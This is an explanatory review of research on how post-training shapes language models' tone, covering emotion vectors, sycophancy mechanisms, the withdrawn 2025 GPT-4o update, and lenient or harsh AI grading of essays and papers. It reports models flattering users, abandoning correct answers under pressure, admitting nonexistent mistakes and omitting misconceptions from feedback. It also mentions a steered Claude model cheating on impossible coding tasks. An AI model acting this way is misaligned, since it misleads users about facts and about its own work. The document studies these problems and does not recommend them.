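But the contests were small, with five poems from each of the three models, so ten of the fifteen came from tuned models. If all the poems were equally pleasant, tuned models would still win all four contests about 20 per cent of the time. The base model won all four for originality, which would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. West and Potts also had versions that had been through only some of the tuning stages, but they didn't show the judges poems from those versions, so the result can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning.

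Another of their experiments shows how tuning can exaggerate a habit that raters probably never rewarded. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose 7 slightly more often than any other number. The tuned versions chose it far more often, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. If a base model's most likely reply to a greeting is cheerful, tuning could similarly make the model give that reply almost every time.

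### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model examines the models' activations as well as their replies. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes each token. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of possible activations.

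To read an emotion vector v from an activation a, they calculated the cosine similarity:

cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the comparison, the researchers measured this value at the colon after the label "Assistant", just before the first word of the reply.

The reading therefore doesn't measure text. It predicts readings during the reply, but the reply's wording may show no sign of it. When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more often on impossible programming tasks, but in one example they found no visible desperation in what it wrote. The vectors also don't show whether the model feels anything.

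Post-training raised the model's readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy". It lowered them for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", but also for "spiteful" and "obstinate". Overall, the readings moved towards lower valence and lower arousal (how energetic or agitated an emotion is). The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally charged questions (a correlation of 0.90), so they weren't confined to upsetting subjects.

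Some replies changed accordingly. When a user called it basically perfect, the base model replied that it was "flattered by your kind words", while the finished model wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

This is good evidence that post-training doesn't always make a model more positive. But the comparison covers all of post-training, so preference tuning could have made the model more enthusiastic while another stage had a larger opposite effect. The vectors also come from the finished model's activations, and the researchers assume they mean the same in the base model. Finally, there is no human baseline, and a model can be more subdued than its base model but still warmer than a human adviser.

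The tuned model seems to have lost more excitement than affection. With a user who had cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both before and after tuning. Strengthening the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic, so a model with a low reading for enthusiasm may still flatter users.

### A positive lean without post-training

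The study of how winning and losing money would feel, by Marks and Vollberg, shows a positive lean in a base model. Models rated amounts from £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The researchers fitted a curve to each set of ratings:

strength of feeling = scale × amount^ρ

In the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the scale was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. The exponent ρ was about 0.07, so the amount of money hardly affected the ratings. The model's average rating was about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. People in the experiment the study was modelled on had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine tuned models also had a larger scale for gains, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points.

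Marks and Vollberg suggest that the positive lean could come from post-training, which may favour agreeable language, or from the positive skew of human writing. The base model's result supports the second explanation, though tuning could still add to the lean.

The researchers treat the base-model result as preliminary, with good reason. It comes from one earlier dataset, with a prompt that had formatting errors and didn't state the odds of winning. The provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test with the corrected prompt. The scale was larger for gains than for losses in only 62 per cent of the 60 simulated participants. The study also has no tuned version of the same model. The closest relative, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, was the only one of the nine models with a smaller scale for gains than for losses, by 1.3 points. Tuning might have removed the lean towards gains, but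 the difference in model size or in the prompt could also explain the result.

The positive lean also depends on how the model is asked. In the two models that rated many outcomes in one prompt, the advantage for gains disappeared or reversed, so the lean should not be treated as a fixed optimism that affects everything a model writes.

### Distress in Gemma

Google's Gemma models show that post-training can make a model's text more negative. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70 per cent of conversations with the tuned Gemma 3 27B contained a reply that scored 5 or more. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 per cent. Some of Gemma's replies turned into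 pleas, text in all capitals and rows of crying emojis.

To find out where Gemma's distressed replies came from, the researchers prefilled the base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with the openings of 20 of those replies. They cut the replies off either near the start or where the first emotional words appeared. They had Claude paraphrase the openings to limit the influence of Gemma's style on the results, and each model then wrote 50 continuations of each opening.

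The three base models behaved much alike, especially on the puzzles. Tuning increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. The tuned Gemma became highly frustrated in 6 per cent of continuations from neutral openings, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. These figures are far below 70 per cent because no user was repeatedly rejecting the answers. The test is also weak evidence about Gemma's ordinary tone, since a model could be cheerful with most users and still become highly frustrated when someone keeps telling it that it is wrong.

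Soligo and colleagues provided the clearest evidence that preference tuning itself can change a model's emotional tone. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and tuned the model on those pairs with DPO. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, including on questions unlike the puzzles. Since they added only this one stage, it almost certainly caused the drop.

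The formula for a fully tuned model makes the size of the change less surprising. Going from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent divides the odds of a frustrated reply by about 180. With beta at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.52 would be enough to produce that drop. Such a gap corresponds to raters choosing the calm reply about 63 per cent of the time, and in these 280 pairs the calm reply was always preferred.

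### What stays the same inside the model

Tuning may change a model's tone without changing how it represents pleasant and unpleasant things. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) extracted a valence vector from each of four versions of OLMo 2 32B by comparing activations on pleasant and unpleasant passages. The vectors hardly differed between training stages, with cosine similarities close to 1. This supports the assumption that Sofroniew and colleagues made about Claude, although the evidence comes from a different model.

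Tuning did change the connection between valence and choice. Berg and Kaiser used transcripts in which a model described two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They added the valence vector to a version's activations while it processed the passages about one zone, switched the vector off, and measured which zone the version then favoured. The effect was close to zero in the base model and small after supervised fine-tuning. It emerged mainly during DPO. Preference tuning seems to have taught the model to make choices using a valence distinction it already had.

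Some of this may again be because base models haven't been trained to answer questions like the final one, which asks for the name of a zone. That explanation doesn't work as well for the difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, since both versions had learned to answer. However, the experiment measures choices between places, so it doesn't show that DPO made the model's own writing happier.

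Another comparison of OLMo checkpoints suggests that emotional concepts come from pretraining. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) had people and models rate 270 emotional situations for qualities such as pleasantness and effort. The models separated emotions more sharply than people did. In OLMo 3 7B, this pattern was present after mid-training, the last phase before post-training, and the different kinds of post-training did not change it.

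### Why tuning has no single direction

Pretraining gives a model its concepts of pleasant and unpleasant, and probably some of the positive bias of human language, but not a consistent tone. The OLMo base model wrote darker fiction than people did, while the Llama base model rated gains more strongly than losses, so a base model's tone depends heavily on the text it is continuing. Post-training narrows this range to a default tone, which in several of these comparisons is calmer and more neutral than the base model's. In the OLMo stories, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the change in net positivity.

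That default depends partly on what the developer wants. One company may ask for warmth, as OpenAI did in its 2025 rules, while another that is worried about flattery may train its model to respond coolly to praise. Other changes are probably accidental. Google probably didn't want Gemma to express despair over number puzzles, but nothing in the model's training prevented it.

Because of these differences, a result for one company's model is poor evidence about another's. GPT-4o had the largest excess of approval in the academic prose comparison, but OpenAI hasn't released its base model or the intermediate versions, so outsiders can't work out which stage of training caused it. A low score for a finished model wouldn't rule out an effect from preference tuning either, because raters may have favoured positive answers while another part of post-training cancelled the effect.

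A more direct test of the raters' influence would tune two copies of one fine-tuned model with the same method and settings. One copy would be tuned on the raters' original choices. The other would be tuned on the same number of comparisons, selected so that the more positive answer won exactly half the time among answers of similar quality. Both copies would share the same base model and example answers, so if the first were more positive than the second, the difference would be due to the preferences in the data.

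## Is flattery the same tendency?

When a model calls a user's weak business plan brilliant, there are two likely explanations. The model may be positive about nearly everything, in which case it would praise a stranger's plan just as much. Or it may be responding to the user, who wrote the plan and hopes for praise. Preference data that doesn't favor positive answers should remove flattery if it is general positivity. But if flattery comes from pleasing the user, a model could write in a neutral tone and still approve of whatever its users had written.

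### Two tests that separate the explanations

An authorship swap presents the same piece of work, such as an essay, to the model as the user's own, as a stranger's and as a rival's. A fair verdict on its quality would be the same each time. The other test involves a user with a gloomy view. Agreeing with that user means being negative, whereas with a hopeful user, agreement and positivity produce the same answer.

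Suppose experienced shopkeepers give the plan for the candle shop 4 out of 10 and a plan for a bakery 7 out of 10. A model then scores both plans, and whichever bias it has shifts the scores it affects by two points.

| What the user says | Experts' mark | Mark under general positivity | Mark under pleasing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wrote this plan for a candle shop." | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| "A stranger wrote this plan for a candle shop." | 4 | 6 | 4 |
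| "My rival wrote this plan for a candle shop." | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| "My cousin wrote this plan for a bakery. I'm sure it will fail." | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Complaints about flattery mostly concern cases like the first row, where the explanations predict the same mark. A real model may have both biases, and the swap can measure each. The stranger's mark minus the experts' mark estimates general positivity. The user's mark minus the stranger's mark estimates the extra favour to the user. The tester should compare marks or verdicts rather than tone, because there are good reasons to speak more gently to an author than to a bystander.

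The gloomy view should also be about something other than the user. Someone who says "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to be contradicted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replying "You did what's right for you", which rejects the statement but still validates the person. Agreeing can also be sycophantic, because *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts validating a user's distorted self-image as sycophancy whether the image is inflated or diminished. The example of the cousin's bakery avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the user's self-image.

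### Feedback that depends on the author

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the swap on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each assistant commented on solutions to maths problems, on arguments and on poems. The first prompts didn't include the user's opinion of the work. The researchers then added a sentence such as "I wrote the poem", "I really like the poem", "I did not write the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original.

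The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user had written or liked the text, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. General positivity can't explain the second result, because it wouldn't make feedback more negative. A user's dislike could be a hint that a proof contains an error, but "I wrote this" is not a hint that the proof is correct. The experiment doesn't show how large any general positivity is, because it compared each assistant's feedback with that same assistant's other feedback and not with an expert's verdict.

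Newer work finds similar effects in moral judgements. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that eight models weighed identical content differently depending on who it supposedly came from. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models judge people's conduct independently and then reply to those people. Models that had judged an action wrong often left that judgement out of the reply. Two models rarely switched from acquitting someone to blaming them (4.0 and 3.5 per cent), so random inconsistency is unlikely to explain the omissions. However, leaving out a criticism is milder than praising the action.

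### What the preference data reward

Sharma and colleagues also provided the first evidence that preference data reward agreement with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ( Σ αᵢ · φᵢ )

Here σ is the logistic function, φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they tie, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

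Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of choices, although an authoritative manner sometimes predicted them better. The same formula included "friendly", "empathetic" and "optimistic" as separate features, so the weight on agreement doesn't just reflect a preference for pleasant answers. In the same collection, Oprea and Bâra found almost no correlation between sentiment and choice, though their method may have hidden one.

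A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, but that is enough to matter after tuning. A 56 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With beta at 0.1, a fully tuned model that began by agreeing half the time would then agree 92 per cent of the time.

The label for agreement is broad, though. GPT-4 labeled which answer agreed better with the user's stated or implied preferences, so an answer could get the label simply by doing what the user wanted. The formula includes a separate feature for relevance, which removes some of this overlap but probably not all of it.

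In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no details, while each endorsement was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

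People also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These people didn't hold the misconceptions, so the result shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool a rater, not that people like others to agree with them. The misconceptions could still be used for a gloomy-user test, because some are gloomy ("vaccines are dangerous") and others are hopeful ("celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders"). If general positivity caused the flattery, reward models would favour agreement mainly with the hopeful ones.

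In preference data on personal advice, manner seems to matter more than agreement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice from PRISM, UltraFeedback and a third dataset. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than dispreferred ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This analysis is much smaller than Sharma and colleagues' and doesn't hold other features constant, so it is weak evidence that raters ignore agreement in advice.

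### Do models side with the user?

The same 2025 study compared eight models with people on 3,027 open-ended questions about relationships, loneliness and similar subjects.

| Behaviour | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 22% | 76% |
| Uses indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 90% |

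Much of this is warm tone and caution, which may suit the question. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to the 2025 preprint of the later study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Those writers have little reason to comfort the person asking.

That later study counted how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. People answering the same questions endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the study reports that the models' rate was "48% higher". Models therefore endorsed about 87 per cent of actions if the difference is in percentage points, as the study's chart labels suggest, or about 58 per cent if it is a relative increase. Both figures exclude replies without an explicit verdict, and the median model gave only 885 replies with one.

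The study also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Any error on these posts favours the writer, so an unbiased judge who made random errors would also look too kind.

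The 2025 study allows a fairer comparison, because readers had blamed the writer in half of its posts and excused the writer in the other half. The last column is calculated from the other two. The corresponding figure for Reddit's readers is 50 per cent.

| Model | Excused a writer whom readers blamed | Blamed a writer whom readers excused | Share of all writers blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 27% |
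| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 65% |
| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% | 41% |

The average model was about 10 percentage points more lenient than Reddit's readers, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was harsher. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the figures come from a version of the test that allowed only a one-word verdict.

Models could still be lenient toward everyone, not just the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that retells 1,591 of these disputes from the other party's side and counts a model as sycophantic if it excuses both narrators. A model that never blamed anyone would also fail this test. Asking the model to judge the other person in each version would help distinguish flattery from general leniency. A model that pleases the user should excuse the narrator and blame the other person,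 while a generally positive model should excuse both.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested verdict and tone separately in an experiment with 804 people, who imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. Half the replies of each kind were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. People who read an affirming reply felt about two points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a critical one, and tone made no significant difference. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed their own real conflict with a chatbot, and the effect of affirmation was about one point.

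Across the study's experiments, people also rated affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Users can therefore reward a favourable verdict with higher ratings even when its tone is neutral.

### Agreement with nothing pleasant in it

Some sycophancy involves no positive content. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions with four possible answers in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. A model that correctly chooses helium may switch to hydrogen once the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". Neither answer is more positive than the other, so a tendency to give positive answers can't cause the switch.

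To find its cause, they looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the answer the user suggested. The subscripts refer to the run with the copied output, the run with the opinion and the run without it. A recovery of 0 means the copied output made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

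In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to influence processing around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer from layer 17 onward. The researchers kept only questions where the model gave in, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100 per cent. Copying the outputs of four early attention heads reduced it to 13.5 per cent. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effect were the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads weren't just copying a word.

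Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on the base version of Llama. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest rose from 0.051 before post-training to 0.116 after it. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers barely changed (0.118 and 0.117). Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing response to claims in the prompt. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show what preference tuning contributed. For the base model, the researchers also replaced "I believe" with a bare statement of the answer, so that model's response may have nothing to do with users.

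Even agreement doesn't come from a single mechanism. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user suggested one, and several of the others seemed to suppress the correct answer. In the older tests by Sharma and colleagues, this kind of challenge led Claude 1.3 to admit nonexistent mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports that three proposed modes of sycophancy look much alike in text but are perfectly separable in a model's activations from layer 14. Vennemeyer and colleagues likewise concluded that praise and false agreement have separate causes inside the model.

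If flattery and agreement were one tendency, they should also rise and fall together during training. Yang and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. The table shows their results averaged across the models.

| Behaviour | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
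| Shares the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates, hedges or accepts the user's framing | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models much more validating but less likely to abandon a correct answer. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was 0.3 points.

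This is strong evidence that preference tuning wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. Human preferences could still have contributed, because the example answers used for fine-tuning may come from models that were preference-tuned. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though two forms of it, biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes, then increased.

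The base-model figures are less certain. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). They found that base models rarely drop a stated answer when a user objects, while every post-trained model does. Yang and colleagues' figure might be high because they used increasingly forceful objections, some with citations. A base model may also change a loosely held answer for reasons other than the objection.

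### The GPT-4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in which user feedback seems to have made a model more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

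A small example shows how this could happen without any change in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, and was then fully tuned on the primary reward alone with beta at 0.1, would flatter 5 per cent of the time. If the two rewards were averaged instead, the flattering answer would score 0.1 higher than the candid one, and the model would flatter 73 per cent of the time.

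OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

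The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

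The episode is better explained by a tendency to please the user than by general positivity. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, whereas a generally positive model would have reassured or calmed them. The episode can't show how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI released several changes together and described its explanation as an early assessment.

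### Turning warmth up and down

The best evidence that positivity and flattery are linked comes from Anthropic's steering experiment, in which Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. Because the researchers changed the vectors directly, the experiment shows a causal link.

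The vectors may represent more than pleasantness, though. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "loving" vector makes "treasure" and "loved" more likely, and "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" less likely. A model that is less likely to write "supposedly" may be less likely to question the user's story, so part of the effect could come from reduced doubt. The "calm" result also suggests that flattery doesn't depend on enthusiasm.

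The experiment also doesn't show that all sycophancy works this way. Strengthening a vector can produce flattery even if the model usually flatters people for other reasons, and the heads that carry a user's opinion about hydrogen may work without any of these vectors. The result doesn't point to preference tuning as the cause either, since post-training as a whole had made this model's emotional readings gloomier. But the "loving" vector was active just before the reply in all 12 everyday situations the researchers used as examples, from a child's first steps to an eviction notice, so it could plausibly influence ordinary personal advice.

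Combining steering with the authorship swap would show whether the "loving" vector makes the model more positive in general or makes it take the user's side. General positivity would raise the marks for the user's, the stranger's and the rival's candle-shop plans equally, while taking the user's side would raise only the mark for the user's plan.

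## Checking whether bad news is softened and risk understated

Kind wording harms a user only when it also makes the facts seem better than they are, because the user then acts on false information. Suppose a bank's adviser thinks the candle-shop plan is weak. The adviser notes that the savings cover less than seven months' rent and that the tenant can't end the lease for five years, and puts the chance of closing within a year at 60 per cent. A chatbot then explains this assessment to the applicant.

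| What the chatbot writes | Effect on the message |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I know you hoped for better news. The adviser thinks the plan is weak." | Keeps the verdict, in gentle words |
| "The adviser thinks the plan needs a little more work." | Makes the verdict milder |
| "The adviser's only concern is the rent." | Leaves out the lease |
| "There is some risk of closing in the first year, perhaps one in four." | Lowers the probability |

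A tester can recognise the gentle wording from the text alone, but needs the adviser's assessment to detect the milder verdict, the missing lease or the lower probability. A sentiment score can't replace that assessment, because the sentence about the rent isn't cheerful.

### Where the ground truth comes from

A source document, such as the adviser's assessment, is the easiest standard to use. The tester lists the document's verdicts, problems and probabilities and checks whether the model's output keeps each one. The adviser could be wrong, so this measures only whether the model relayed the source faithfully.

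When the model makes the judgement itself, the tester needs expert grades to compare with the model's, and experts disagree. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in British psychology degrees. A model's grade may therefore differ from one expert's by no more than a second expert's would.

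The best way to check a model's probabilities is to compare them with known outcomes. This requires many cases, because a single forecast of 60 per cent is compatible with either result. If 60 of 100 similar shops close and the model's forecasts of closure average 40 per cent, the model has understated the risk by 20 percentage points.

### A worked example from students' weakest answers

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) uses 3,041 answers by computer science students at a Spanish university, each with an instructor's grade from 0 to 10 and a comment. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the same answers after reading the question and an ideal answer. The table covers the answers that the instructor graded 0 to 2.

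| Comments on the weakest answers | Instructor | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average VADER score (−1 to 1) | −0.07 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Point out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |

The VADER scores show a difference in tone, which could be harmless, but the last row shows a difference in what students are told. In every 1,000 of these answers, the instructor would point out a misconception in 315 and a model in at most 70. Even if the instructor also flagged all 70, the model would leave out the misconception in 245 of the 315, or 78 per cent. A student with one of these misconceptions who read only the model's comment would usually not learn that they had misunderstood something.

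The measure of misconceptions is rough because Zhao and colleagues searched the comments for fragments such as "confus" and "incorrect", so a comment that explained an error in other words wouldn't count. The models' comments also averaged only 23 to 28 words, compared with the instructor's 59, although they were usually long enough to include a suggestion.

Praise in a comment appears to be a poor guide to how lenient the grade is. Over all the answers, Qwen graded 1.28 points higher than the instructor, Gemini 0.06 higher and DeepSeek 0.55 lower. Although DeepSeek was stricter, it included praise in 83.5 per cent of its comments, against the instructor's 63.7 per cent. It also pointed out missing content more often.

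Zhao and colleagues did not test what caused these results. The models may have left out misconceptions to avoid telling students they were wrong, but a lack of knowledge would explain the omission equally well. An ideal answer makes it easy to see what a student left out, but it doesn't describe how students tend to misunderstand the subject, which an experienced instructor knows.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in LLM feedback on statistics exams. One comment on an incorrect answer begins "Good work" and then reminds the student to address all parts of the question. The reminder conveys some of the criticism, but the opening praise is false. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may be responsible, citing earlier work on sycophancy by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, but they did not compare models before and after such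 training.

### Generous to weak work, harsh on strong work

A model can mark weak work generously without being lenient overall. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, where 70 or more out of 100 earns a First, the top class of degree. The models' marks were on average 11.6 points too high for work that human markers had given less than 50, and 11.9 points too low for work that had earned a First. Overall, the models were slightly harsh, by 0.8 to 4.2 points depending on the model and the university.

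A straight line describes the pattern well. The models' combined marks averaged 60.9, the human marks averaged about 63.5, and each extra point from a human marker added only about 0.27 points to the models' mark:

model's mark ≈ 60.9 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

| Human mark | Model's mark from the formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55.9 | +10.9 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 75 | 64.0 | −11.0 |

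If the models simply favoured positive verdicts, they would also raise the mark of 75, or at least leave it alone. A marker who can't tell good work from bad can avoid very large errors by giving everything a middling mark. An inability to judge quality therefore explains this pattern better than a bias towards positive verdicts.

Some of the squeeze is a statistical artefact. An essay may have received 45 partly because its marker was unusually harsh that day, in which case a second person, like the model, would probably score it higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) checked for this using English school essays that two trained people had scored, sorting the essays by the first person's score and comparing the models' scores with the second person's. The squeeze remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

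The same study provides some of the strongest evidence against general leniency. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven scored lower than the human markers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 189 points lower. Only Llama 3.3 70B scored higher, by 30 points on average. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, whose markers may have been generous. The English essays avoid this problem because trained raters scored them. All 11 models tested on those essays were harsher than the raters, by 12 to 31 per cent of the scale on average. The two raters differed from each other by about 1 per cent.

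Severity also changed sharply between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A finding that AI graders are lenient or harsh may therefore not hold for the next version of a model.

These models returned only numbers and didn't write to the students. A model that doesn't soften the score it gives a researcher might still soften its feedback to the student. Asking for the score and the feedback in separate prompts would test this. If an essay scored a 4 but the feedback implies a 7, the low score shows that the model could detect the essay's weakness, so an inability to detect it can't explain the milder feedback.

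### Scores in peer review

Abdulhai and colleagues compared model-written and human reviews of machine-learning papers, but the people who had a chatbot write their reviews may have been lenient themselves. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) avoided this problem in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* by having GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 submissions, without telling it to be kind or harsh. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o scored papers that people seemed to have written unaided 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, and papers with signs of AI assistance 2.2 points higher.

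GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, so the weakest papers gained most. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) also found that models inflated the scores of weak papers most. Papers with a human average of 2.5 or less got at least a 3 from models, and the inflation was smaller for papers that people rated 7 or higher. The models again pull scores towards one point, but here it is high enough that weak papers get recommended for acceptance.

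People who used AI help with their reviews were much less generous, giving scores about 0.25 points higher than other human reviewers did. They may have lowered the model's score, asked it for a more critical review, or used it only to write out their own criticisms.

The best evidence against a simple positive lean in GPT-4o is that it was stricter than the ICLR conference when given the role of a senior reviewer, who reads all the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. Given the reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o recommended accepting 44 (19.1 per cent). The conference had accepted all 44 and another 63, for a total of 107 (46.5 per cent). A model that favours good news should have been generous both as a reviewer and as a senior reviewer. Sharma, Joachims and Dean suggest that GPT-4o may not have known how reviewers use the scale. For example, an 8 officially means "Accept", but reviewers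 generally give it only to very good papers.

Not all newer models are as lenient as GPT-4o when reviewing papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) took 300 papers from the 2026 conference: 100 rejected, 100 accepted for a poster and 100 chosen for a talk, the highest honour. They removed the decisions from the documents and had each model review every paper. The table shows the median scores.

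| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers about the same scores as people did, and scored the best papers lower. Gemini gave higher scores than people in every category, including a score of 8 for 16 of the 100 rejected papers. People could distinguish papers accepted as posters from those accepted as talks, but none of the three models could. That comparison somewhat favours the people, because their scores had helped determine which papers got a talk.

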